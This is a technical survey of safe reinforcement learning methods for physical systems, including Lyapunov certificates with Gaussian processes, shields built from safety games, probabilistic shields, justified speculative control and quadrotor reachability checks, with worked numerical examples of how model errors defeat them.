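The test is fair in one respect, because underestimating the mass makes the motor seem stronger than it is, and the method handled this over-permissive error. But the wrong mass and the missing friction (a drag proportional to speed) cause smooth errors, which Berkenkamp and colleagues chose their kernel to capture. They also fixed β at 2, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, as with SafeOpt.

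### A motor that is weaker than the model

A small example shows how the return can fail. Let the state x be a single number with its resting point at 0. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step, so the next state is 1.2x + u, where u is the motor's input. The policy u = −0.7x halves the deviation at every step. But the motor can't deliver more than 0.7 in either direction, and the engineers don't know this. Beyond x = 1 the motor is at its maximum, and the next state is 1.2x − 0.7. The deviation still shrinks as long as x is below 3.5, but beyond that point it grows whatever the motor does.

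Suppose the engineers use v(x) = |x|, a safe seed from −1 to 1 and β = 2. They consider states from −5 to 5, and before any data arrive their GP gives the model error a standard deviation of 0.2 everywhere. With a grid of τ = 0.01, the margin L_Δ·τ is 0.03. A positive state x then passes the test if 0.5x + 0.4 < x − 0.03, which is true for every x above 0.86. By symmetry, every x below −0.86 also passes. The seed covers the states in between, so the whole range is certified before the first measurement.

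The learner moves outwards from x = 1 with the action +0.7, which takes it to 1.9, 2.98 and 4.28. The method permits each step because even the worst case stays below 5. The motor can deliver 0.7, so every prediction on the way out is exactly right. At 4.28 the policy takes over and commands −3.0, but the motor delivers only −0.7. The system drifts to 4.43, then 4.62, and never returns. The readings on the way out could not reveal the model's error, because the model was wrong only about large actions and the learner had not needed one until it tried to return.

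The model could have been tested safely at x = 2. There the policy's action is −1.4, and the model predicts a next state of 1.0, with a band from 0.6 to 1.4. The true next state is 1.7, which is outside the band and so contradicts the model, but the system still returns to rest. The same is true for any x between about 1.57 and 3.5, a far wider window than the one on the dial in the first section.

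The sampling rule ranks experiments by uncertainty and ignores how much the return depends on them, so it doesn't direct the learner to that window. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest keeping exploratory actions close to the policy's own, because measurements of very different actions rarely enlarge the region. They recommend this for efficiency, but it would also help with safety here. A learner that tries the policy's own action at gradually increasing distances finds out that the motor is weak while it can still get back.

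### Friction and other sudden changes

The weak motor gives some warning because its effect builds up gradually. Suppose instead that the machine's wheels lose all grip at x = 1.5, so that beyond this point the next state is 1.2x whatever the action. The model is still right at 1.49, but at 1.51 no action can bring the machine back, so no safe measurement of the motion can reveal the danger in advance.

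Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude such systems by assuming that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. They say that this kind of safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, because a slight change of policy in a discontinuous system can lead to drastically different behaviour.

Friction often produces jumps of this kind. A block at rest resists a push up to some threshold and then suddenly slides. *Data-efficient Model Learning and Prediction for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks* (2019) simulated a block that slides freely, sticks at a rough spot and may then break loose, when its speed jumps to 5 metres per second. A standard GP model captured neither the sticking nor the slipping, yet its average score over ten restarts was better than those of two other models that had partly captured the slip. A good average score can therefore hide errors at the jumps, where accuracy matters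 most to a certificate.

Engineers can build a jump into the model if they know where it is. *Nonparametric Inverse Dynamic Models for Multimodal Interactive Robots* (2019) gives the GP the direction of motion as an extra input, because friction reverses with direction and a GP on its own is smooth. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) adds a second GP that is active only below a chosen speed. But a safe learner has no data from which to add a jump that lies at an unknown place outside the certified set.

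### Lyapunov constraints on an average cost

Some papers use Lyapunov functions for a much weaker kind of safety. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study constrained Markov decision problems, in which each state x has a cost d(x) and the expected total cost from the starting state x₀ may not exceed a limit d₀. Their Lyapunov function L satisfies

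d(x) + Σ P(x′ | x)·L(x′) ≤ L(x) and L(x₀) ≤ d₀,

where the sum runs over all possible next states x′ and P(x′ | x) is the probability of reaching each one under the policy. L(x) is a kind of budget, which has to cover the cost at x plus the average budget needed from the next state onwards. Because the condition involves an average over next states, a single trajectory can go far over budget.

In the main test, an agent crossed a grid of 625 squares with obstacles on 30% of them, and a policy counted as safe if it hit at most five obstacles per trip on average. A policy that hits ten obstacles on half of its trips and none on the others meets this limit. Limiting the average may be reasonable for tyre wear, but a drone may not survive hitting a single obstacle.

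A strict limit narrows the gap. If each failure has a cost of 1 and d₀ is 0.01, the chance of a failure is at most 1%, because the expected number of failures is never smaller than the chance of having at least one. But the limit holds only if the transition probabilities, or the cost estimates learned in their place, are accurate. In their learning algorithms, Chow and colleagues estimate these costs with neural networks, and they expect safety during training only if the networks' errors are small. Their learning experiments also began with a random policy instead of a safe seed, so nothing ensured safety until the algorithm found a safe policy. After that, the later policies remained safe.

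The follow-up for robots with continuous movements, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), keeps the same definition of safety. As and colleagues combine the two approaches. They require the highest expected cost under any model in the uncertainty set to stay within the limit. This accounts for uncertainty about the model but still averages the cost over trajectories.

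### Exploring down to a tolerance

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, remove the assumption that the learner can start from any state. Their system follows one continuous trajectory without resets. They also avoid using a grid over all states, which grows quickly with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a grid would need 10,000 points for a pendulum with two variables and a trillion for their simulated drone with six.

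The learner plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The plan must respect the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model in the uncertainty set. It must also pass through a state where the confidence band is wider than a tolerance ε_d under at least one of those models. The real system may miss that state because the dynamics are uncertain, but the gap between the planned and actual paths is then informative. Exploration ends when no such plan exists.

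They call the result maximum safe dynamics exploration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a constraint and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. The learner can then certify, with a few extra steps to get into position, every policy that is truly safe by a margin ε and connected by a continuous path of safe policies to those it could certify before exploring. As with SafeOpt, the learner cannot reach safe policies that are separated from these by unsafe ones.

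The theorem requires conditions on the RKHS norm, the Lipschitz constants and the noise similar to those of SafeOpt. It also requires an initial safe set within which the learner can steer from any state to any other, whichever model in the uncertainty set is true.

The tolerance can be as small as the user likes, subject to the noise, but that condition can be severe. The formula is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(ε_c + η)·Σ (L + L_w)ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to H − 1,

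where ε_c is the precision the learner aims for in its measurements, η is the largest possible disturbance and H is the number of steps in the plan. L and L_w are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics under the policy and of the band's width. With L = 1.2, L_w = 0.3 and H = 20, the sum is about 6,650, so a disturbance of only 0.001 keeps ε_d above roughly 2. If L + L_w is below 1, the sum stays small however long the plan is. The formula describes the worst case, and the method did much better than that in simulation. A version that explores only as far as its task requires followed a reference path with a drone and a racing car, and its accumulated tracking error was about a tenth of that of two simpler methods.

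The end of exploration is not evidence that the model is correct, since a narrow band can still be wrong. Bands that contradict each other would leave the uncertainty set empty, much as in SafeOpt, so an empty set could serve as a check. But the published algorithm would then find no model under which a plan reaches an uncertain state, so it would stop just as it does when exploration is complete.

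### Coverage as an internal check

A more direct check on a confidence band is its coverage, the share of test points that fall inside it. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, the 2026 study in which the certified set grew by 27.7%, reports the coverage for each of its twelve iterations. The intervals were supposed to contain 95% of the test points, but they contained 37% in the first three iterations and all of them from the fourth onwards.

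The system broke no constraint in the first three iterations either, although the typical prediction error, 1.11, was about six times the GP's average standard deviation. So a system can avoid violations even when the GP's band is badly wrong. In the method's favour, nearly all of the growth came in the fourth iteration, when the certified set grew from 3,900 to 4,958, so the larger set relied on the better model.

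The study also compared kernels on the same system. With the squared exponential kernel, the GP explained 91% of the variation in the test data, but its intervals covered only 34% of the points. One of the rougher Matérn kernels predicted less accurately, but its intervals covered 74.5%. A quadratic kernel's intervals covered all the points, because the true model error was quadratic. On a second simulated system of three connected water tanks, the squared exponential kernel's intervals covered 99.6% of the points for the first tank but only 54.3% for the second, so checking the first tank alone would have made the intervals seem reliable.

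The paper's remedy is to multiply the standard deviations by a constant until the intervals contain at least 95% of held-out data. It also recommends repeating this coverage check periodically, since an underestimated variance can make the certified set too large. But 95% is a modest target, because a Lyapunov certificate requires the intervals to be valid at every grid point in the region.

Low coverage is much stronger evidence against a model than high coverage is for it. The band is supposed to hold everywhere, so 37% coverage at any group of safe test points is enough to reject the model. If 300 test points drawn at random from the certified set all fall inside the band, the share of misses in that set is probably below 1%, but this estimate applies only to points drawn in the same way. Engineers can place test points anywhere in a simulation, but on a real plant they first have to bring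 the system to each point safely.

The machine with the weak motor shows how large the difference can be. Under its policy, the model is exactly right between −1 and 1, so coverage there is 100% however many points the engineers test. Between 1.57 and 5, coverage with the original band is 0%. Rescaling the standard deviations wouldn't help, because the data from the inner region show no errors that would justify widening them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists as an open problem whether Lyapunov certificates remain valid when a learned function replaces the true one and conditions differ from those in the data.

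A stricter check would fit the GP to the inner part of the certified set and measure its coverage in the outer part. This resembles how the method certifies new states, which also involves predicting outwards from the data. The check would expose the weak motor if the outer part reached x = 2 and the test used the policy's own actions, but it would not expose a loss of grip that begins just beyond the last state the learner has visited.

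## Shields built from an abstract model of the environment

Lyapunov methods assume smooth dynamics, so they fail when grip is suddenly lost. Shielding does not need this assumption. Engineers write down everything the environment might do next, and a program works out which actions are safe in every one of those cases. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learning systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

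### The safety game

The engineers state the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on", so G(level < 100) requires that a tank never reach 100 litres. The engineers also supply an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that lists which observations can follow each action. It contains no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow every transition the real environment can make.

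A program turns the rule and the abstraction into a game between two players. In each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if the rule is ever broken. To find the states from which the system can always avoid losing, the program starts with all the states that obey the rule. It then repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force play out of the set on the next turn, until no such states remain. The states that are left form the winning region, which serves as the certified safe set. An action is allowed if it keeps play inside this region whatever the environment does next.

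The shield enforces the result at runtime, either by giving the learner a list of allowed actions or by replacing any proposed action that isn't allowed. The designers can also penalise the learner for proposing an action that the shield replaced, although the action was never tried. That penalty comes from the abstraction, not the environment, so the learner learns from any mistake in the abstraction as if it were experience.

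### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, depending on demand. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy, but nobody has described in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

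The resulting game has 602 states and can be solved with simple arithmetic. If the valve opens at 93 litres and nobody draws water, the level rises by 2 litres per second for three seconds and reaches 99. From 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the level falls to 1 after three seconds of full demand. Below 4, an open valve therefore has to stay open, which is safe because the inflow is never smaller than the outflow.

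The shielded learners reached the best policy much faster than the unshielded ones. In grid-world tests, where a robot had to avoid walls, bombs and a moving opponent, only the unshielded learners incurred penalties for unsafe behaviour. But the abstraction in those tests was exact, so the results don't show what happens when it is wrong.

### Changing one flow rate

Suppose the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, while the abstraction still allows at most 2. Opening the valve is then safe only up to 90 litres, but the shield permits it up to 93. If the learner opens it at 93 and nobody draws water, the level goes to 96, 99 and 102. The first reading already contradicts the abstraction, but the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, so the system must break either the wear rule or the tank's limit. If the valve has already been open for a while, the shield lets it stay open at 97,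 and no reading contradicts the abstraction until the level reaches 100 and the tank overflows.

The learner has a better chance of an early warning than it did with the dial in the first section. A rise from 50 to 53 litres refutes the abstraction just as well and does no harm, and the tank passes through the middle levels many times. But demand can hide the error. While people draw 1 litre per second, an inflow of 3 raises the level by only 2, which the abstraction allows. If demand is high whenever the valve is open, every reading fits the abstraction until one evening when demand stops with the tank nearly full. A wrong permission shows up only when the environment makes a transition that the abstraction ruled out, which the learner can't cause at will.

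Now suppose the original rates are right, but the engineers cautiously assume that the inflow could reach 10 litres per second. Three seconds could then add 30 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 69 litres. It also forbids keeping the valve open above 89 litres, so the level never rises above 91. The learner sees the level rise by 0 to 2 litres per second, all of which the abstraction allows. Because the abstraction contains no probabilities, even a million rises of 2 litres would not be evidence against a possible rise of 10.

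An engineer who read the log might still lower the limit, assuming that the valve behaves the same way at every level. But if the limit was set for fear that the valve might jam open when the tank is nearly full, readings from lower levels provide little evidence about whether it would. The relevant test is to open the valve at 80 litres, which the shield blocks. With an assumed inflow of 33 litres per second, the winning region is empty, so there is no shield.

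Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible for the given abstraction. For any action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action could lead to an unavoidable violation. So observations that fit the abstraction can't justify lifting a block, which would require changing the abstraction itself.

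### After a contradiction

If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, in which the system has already won. They designed it this way because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. They also point out that such an event in the field proves the abstraction wrong, so the shield can detect the error without extra overhead. But the paradise state allows every action, so on the tank with the stronger inflow, the shield would stop protecting the system at 96 litres, two seconds before the overflow.

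Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use detected violations of a shield's assumptions to repair the shield. Their example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and its behaviour is undefined if they do. When this happens, a checker detects the violation and pauses the learner. A second program then weakens the broken assumption just enough to fit what happened and rebuilds the shield.

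Sometimes no controller can meet the safety rule under the weaker assumption, so the program weakens the rule too. This is unavoidable for the pump, which can't be both on and off. Georgescu and colleagues report perfect logical compliance in their experiments, but compliance means less after a repair has relaxed the rule. The checker also reacts only to events that the assumption forbids, so an overly cautious assumption never triggers a repair.

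### Probabilistic shields

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however unlikely. In many environments this rules out nearly every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Its δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available. In one common version, it allows an action if δ times that action's risk is no more than the safest action's risk. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest.

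This limits the risk of each choice but not of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. An agent faces two optional gambles in a row, each with a 10% chance of failure, followed by an unavoidable 10% risk. Either gamble alone raises the risk of failure from 10% to 19%, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. An agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

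They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a given limit and still allow every policy that meets that limit. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent left or right, and each side offers a safe action and a fatal one. With a limit of 50%, a policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side is acceptable, but one that chooses it on both sides is not, because the agent is certain to die. When the agent is on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow the unacceptable one.

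In the power-management benchmark, a reward-seeking agent failed with probability 47.9% under an additive version of the δ-shield, exactly as often as with no shield. The limits on the failure probability in the three tests were 1%, 5% and 20%. A new shield that tracks the agent's earlier choices reduced this probability to 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2%, while still allowing at least 79% of the agent's choices. All these shields had the exact model, so the failures came from the rule for choosing actions, not from wrong probabilities.

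Tolerating some risk also makes it harder to tell from failures that the model is wrong. If a shield keeps the risk at 5% per run, the probability of at least one failure in 20 runs is 64%, so a single accident doesn't show that the model is wrong. Four or more failures would be strong evidence against the claimed limit, since the probability of that is only 1.6%. Engineers can learn more by checking the predicted frequencies of harmless transitions, provided the learner makes those transitions often enough.

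### Shields learned from data

Unknown transition probabilities can be estimated from experience, but the estimates can understate the risk of events that haven't happened yet. If an action has caused no crash in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its crash risk is zero, even though a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compared shields built from the two kinds of estimate. Shields built from the simple estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Shields built from the worst case within the intervals met it, but with too few samples the intervals were too wide for a shield to exist. Even the intervals can't show that an unseen transition is impossible. The engineers must know in advance which transitions exist, or assume that every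 existing transition has at least some minimum probability. A valve that sticks once in 10,000 operations could easily violate the second assumption.

Their samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses records left by an earlier policy. This avoids new experiments, but the records cover only what that policy did.

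Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent collect the data while the shield is running. They assume the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The shield is meant to limit the risk over the next 100 steps to 5%. If no action meets that limit, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

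The shield was expected to allow more actions as data came in, but it could get stuck. It can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one that hasn't been tried enough, so it blocks both, which prevents further trials of the second kind. When the agent had to obey the shield at every step, it stopped trying new actions once it had found one acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

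Their remedy is to switch the shield off occasionally. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the agent picks at random from all actions, including the blocked ones, or about five such picks in a 100-step episode. These picks let the agent discover that a blocked action is safe, but any of them could cause an accident.

The risk of the final policies also depended on how often the shield was updated. The table shows the probability that an episode under the final policy is unsafe.

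| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Ant passing a predator | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Ground with sinkholes | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Choice of two roads | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flight near a gravity well | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

Near the gravity well, the shield helped greatly, since an unshielded agent's final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes. Even a shield with the true probabilities had a failure rate of 4.5%. The aircraft's risk stayed above 5% because the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often. The intervals for that route narrowed while those for other routes stayed wide, so the mediocre route looked safest and the shield kept the agent on it. An over-restrictive model can therefore cause accidents by blocking a safer alternative.

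How far the shield looks ahead also matters. On the two roads, one of which is more rewarding but carries a risk at each step, the policy failed in 40.1% of episodes with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, and in none with 100 steps or more.

Data gathered in safe conditions can loosen a shield without such gambles if the unknown quantity is the same everywhere. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train whose real acceleration is an unknown linear function of the commanded one. The train can measure its response far from any danger, then calculate how late it may brake. If the guaranteed deceleration rises from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 40 metres per second falls from 1,600 to 1,000 metres.

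This works only if the response really is the same everywhere. If wet rails near the station cut the deceleration to 0.6, a train that starts braking 1,000 metres out passes its stopping point at 20 metres per second. The earlier measurements were accurate but came from dry track. Feng and colleagues also require that new data never turn a state from safe to unsafe, so the shield can only become more permissive. That is reasonable as long as the assumptions hold, but it leaves no way to withdraw a permission if they turn out to be false. (A second version allows the track's slope to vary, within a known Lipschitz constant.)

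### Justified speculative control

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) ask what a learner should do once it has seen that its model is wrong. They start with a computer-checked proof that certain control choices are safe if the machine obeys given differential equations. A tool called ModelPlex then derives two checks from this proof that are fast enough to run during operation.

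The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and checks whether the proof covers that action. The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the new state, and checks whether the equations allow that transition. If a car moving at 10 metres per second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the equations predict that after one second it will be moving at 12 metres per second and will have travelled 11 metres. If the instruments show a speed of 11 metres per second instead, the transition fails the model monitor's check.

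Under justified speculative control, as long as the model monitor confirms the model, the learner may take only actions that pass the controller monitor. If the last transition doesn't fit the model, the learner may take any action. The system repeats this test at every step, so the restriction returns once a transition fits again. But the full model monitor also fails if the last action wasn't one the proof allows, so a learner that takes such an action while unrestricted stays unrestricted for the next step.

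The argument for lifting the restriction is that only the proof justified it, and the proof no longer applies. A rule derived for dry roads might force a car to brake hard on ice, where steering away would be better. Keeping the rule could block the only action that avoids a crash and prevent the car from gathering experience that would show how the real environment behaves.

The drawback is that the learner loses its protection when the least is known about what will happen next. Fulton and Platzer prove safety only for environments that the model describes accurately. The monitor also reports a mismatch after it has happened, which may be too late. ModelPlex monitors can also be conservative, meaning that they sometimes report a mismatch when there is none. Such a false alarm frees the learner from restrictions that were valid, whereas in most safety systems it would be harmless. A controller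 monitor more commonly replaces a forbidden action with one from a fallback controller, as *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes. This keeps the machine under control, although the fallback's safety depends on the same model.

Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated cruise control that had to follow another car without hitting it. They trained each learner for up to 100,000 steps and then ran its policy from 12,848 starting states. With an accurate model, the shielded learner never crashed, while an ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them. But the shielded learner lost the car ahead in 12,375 cases and followed it steadily in only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner.

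The researchers then made the model inaccurate by giving the distance between the cars a 5% chance of shifting by 2 units. After the longest training, the shielded learner crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. A further version rewarded the learner for returning to behaviour that the model describes. At perturbation levels of 5%, 25% and 50%, this version crashed from 2, 16 and 34 starting states, compared with 3, 18 and 41 for the original method.

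These results support the use of a verified shield, but they give little evidence about whether lifting it helps. The tests include no learner that kept the restrictions after a mismatch, so the low crash counts may be due entirely to the steps on which the shield was active. The error was also an occasional jolt, after which the equations were right again. A car with permanently weak brakes would be a harder test, because its model would fail whenever it braked and the learner would have no valid proof to return to. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tries to solve this problem by using several verified models.

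## Quadrotors that check their model in flight

The model monitor in justified speculative control checks whether each transition fits the model, and a mismatch frees the learner from its restrictions. Fisac and colleagues did the opposite with quadrotors, drones with four rotors. During flight, their program keeps recalculating the probability that the certificate's main assumption still holds. If that probability falls too low, a safe controller takes over, even where the certificate would still let the learner fly without restrictions.

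### A game against the disturbance

Fisac and colleagues split the drone's dynamics into a known part and an unknown part. In vertical flight the state x consists of altitude and vertical speed, and the acceleration is

k·u + g + k₀ + d(x),

where u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and g is gravity, −9.8 metres per second squared. The team measured the constants k and k₀ by running the motors with the drone on a scale. The disturbance d(x) stands for everything else, such as the way air behaves close to the floor. They assume that it varies smoothly with the state and doesn't depend on the thrust command.

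For each state x, the certificate needs an interval that is supposed to contain d(x). Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses these intervals to treat safety as a game between two players (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*). One player picks the thrust to keep the drone away from the floor and ceiling. The other picks disturbances from the intervals to make the drone hit the floor or ceiling, and may react instantly to the first player's choice. Real air disturbances aren't chosen to cause a crash, but a controller that keeps the drone safe under the worst sequence of disturbances also keeps it safe under every milder one.

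Let l(x) be the distance to the nearer of the two surfaces, counted as negative once the drone has gone through it. The safety value V(x) is the smallest distance the drone will ever have, starting from x, if both players play perfectly. The certified safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least 0, and it is the largest safe set that the assumed intervals allow. A computer finds V on a grid of states by working backwards from a final time T, where V = l, with the equation

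min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d (∂V/∂x)·f(x, u, d) } = 0.

Here f is the rate of change of the state. The first term keeps V from exceeding the current distance, and the second carries the value backwards along the motion. The solution also gives the safe controller, which always picks the thrust that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance.

Suppose full thrust can accelerate a drone upwards at 4 metres per second squared, and the disturbance interval is ±1.5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, full thrust slows a fall by only 2.5 metres per second squared, so a drone falling at 2 metres per second needs 0.8 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre above the floor, V is 0.2 metres. The learner can still choose any action, but it must give up control when V reaches 0.

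The intervals don't have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that if they are correct at every state where V = 0.3, for instance, the safe controller can keep V from falling below 0.3, however wrong the intervals are nearer the floor. This works because the drone can't get from V = 0.5 to V = 0 without passing through every value in between. But the controller has to take over before V falls below 0.3, so they want it to step in early, when readings cast doubt on the model, as well as at the edge of the certified safe set.

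### The probability that the interval still holds

A GP computes the intervals from readings of d, each of which is the difference between the measured acceleration and the one the formula predicts. The GP calculates a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the interval runs from d̄ − zσ to d̄ + zσ. The engineers choose z so that the interval contains d(x) with probability p, which was 0.95 in the flights (z = 1.96). This probability applies to each state separately, whereas SafeOpt's theorem requires a band that holds at all settings together.

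In one flight, the program took about two seconds to compute a new certificate, and larger problems can take minutes. Readings keep arriving in the meantime. They change the GP's mean to m(x) and its standard deviation to s(x), while the certificate still relies on the old interval, from d₋ to d₊. The local safety confidence λ(x) is the probability that the updated GP gives to the old interval:

λ(x) = ½·[erf((d₊ − m)/(s√2)) − erf((d₋ − m)/(s√2))],

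where erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. (If the disturbance has several components, λ is the product of one such term for each.) Immediately after an update, λ equals p everywhere. From then on, the learner keeps control only while V(x) is above 0 and λ(x) is above a threshold λ₀, which the designers set somewhere below p.

Suppose the old mean was 0 and σ was 0.5, so the interval is ±0.98. New readings move the mean to −0.8 and leave the standard deviation at 0.5. The lower edge of the interval is now 0.36 standard deviations from the mean, and λ falls from 0.95 to 0.64. If the threshold λ₀ is 0.8, the safe controller takes over, even though the new mean is still inside the interval. A shift of about 0.56 would have been enough to trigger the switch.

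This check uses the values of the readings, which don't affect a GP's standard deviation. In the first section's example, readings of 1 and −3 narrowed the band at a neighbouring setting by the same amount. But if the old interval there is ±1.96, λ rises to 0.97 after the reading of 1 and drops to 0.23 after the reading of −3.

Raising p widens the intervals and shrinks the certified safe set, possibly to nothing. Lowering p enlarges the set but makes later readings more likely to undermine its certificate. If λ₀ is close to p, even small deviations cause the safe controller to take over. If λ₀ is much lower than p, the disturbance is more likely to leave the interval before the safe controller acts.

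Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger check that matches their theorem. It calculates the probability that the intervals are correct along a whole level of V between the drone's current value and 0. That requires a joint probability over many states, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 at a time. The flights therefore used λ, which covers just the drone's current state. It guarantees only that, at that moment, the safe controller keeps V from falling with a probability of at least λ(x).

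### Three flight experiments

In the first experiment, a drone started in mid-air with an untrained learner that gave no useful commands, so the drone went into free fall. The certificate used a fixed interval of ±1.5 metres per second squared, and the λ check was off. When V reached 0, the safe controller applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. The learner had little success at first, but after about 40 seconds it got the drone to climb. After 60 seconds the drone was roughly following a path that alternated between altitudes of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The takeovers slowed learning, because this type of learner improves only by seeing the results of its own commands.

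In the second experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on every part of the system. The drone started with the same ±1.5 interval and computed its first GP model from 10 seconds of data. That model was over-permissive, and the new certified safe set extended too close to the floor. Soon after the drone began using this set, the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of the GP's interval. λ fell, and the safe controller kept the drone from descending. A second model, from 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, and λ caused no further takeovers. The drone had stayed inside this final safe set throughout the flight, even before the program computed it.

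This is evidence in favour of the check. Exploration had produced a bad certificate, ordinary flight data contradicted it, and the drone retreated in time to fit a better model.

The third experiment tested a change that the program had no advance information about. A lighter drone followed a slow up-and-down path under an interval of ±2 metres per second squared, which amply covered its normal model error. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The drone used some of its motor power to hold its position against the wind, and this disturbed its vertical motion, most strongly near the floor. The program did not recompute the certificate during these flights.

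Without the λ check, the drone entered the disturbed air and hit the ground several times. With the check, λ dropped as the drone descended, and the safe controller took the drone back up. This happened again when the path led back into the wind. Fisac and colleagues show only one flight of each kind, but the comparison is direct because the check was the only part of the system that differed.

### How the check can fail

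The fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the drone could measure the error while it still had room to retreat. A sudden change would be much harder to handle. Suppose the drone from the earlier example falls at 2 metres per second into a downdraught that begins 1 metre above the floor and accelerates it downwards at 3 metres per second squared. Above that height, every reading fits the model. Even if λ drops sharply at once and the safe controller applies full thrust, the drone decelerates at only 1 metre per second squared. It would need 2 metres to stop but has only 1, so it hits the floor at about 1.4 metres per second. If it had entered the downdraught at 1 metre per second, it would have stopped within half a metre.

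λ also depends on the GP that produced the doubtful interval. Fisac and colleagues refit the kernel's parameters only when they compute a new certificate, because refitting them after each reading takes too long. Between updates, a wrong parameter can hide a surprise. Suppose the interval is ±1.96, the GP's standard deviation is 1, and the drone reads −3. If the GP's setting for measurement noise is 0.1, the mean moves almost all the way to −3 and λ falls to nearly 0. If the setting is 2, the GP attributes most of the surprise to noise and λ is still 0.93. It would take four such readings in the same place to bring λ below 0.8, and a falling drone may not have time for them.

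The retreat also relies on the model in doubt. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a safety filter as a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between them. One certificate typically supplies what both the monitor and the fallback need. In Fisac and colleagues' system, the safe controller takes its commands from V, which the program computed with the old interval. When λ falls to 0.6, the guaranteed probability that this controller won't reduce V also falls to 0.6. That figure is a lower limit, since an unexpected upward push also counts as a model error but does no harm near the floor. Vertical flight is also an easier case, because full thrust is the right response to a fall whatever the exact size of the disturbance. A drone between two walls might need to know which way the wind will push it.

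The check can miss errors that depend on the command. Suppose full thrust normally accelerates the drone upwards at 4 metres per second squared, because the motors provide 13.8 and gravity subtracts 9.8. Now suppose a weak battery cuts the thrust by 30%. While the drone falls with its motors off, all its readings match the model, because there is no thrust to lose. When the safe controller commands full thrust, the motors provide only 9.7, which is less than gravity, so the drone keeps speeding up until it hits the floor. Like the weak motor in the section on Lyapunov methods, this error breaks the assumption that d doesn't depend on the command.

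Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, point out that earlier Hamilton-Jacobi work with GPs left out errors of this kind. Their method sets separate limits on the error in the part of the model that the command multiplies and on the error in the rest. They derive both limits from how much several neural networks' predictions disagree, which they describe as a heuristic measure. The certificate is valid only if the real errors stay within both limits at every state, but networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong.

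### Event-triggered safe optimization

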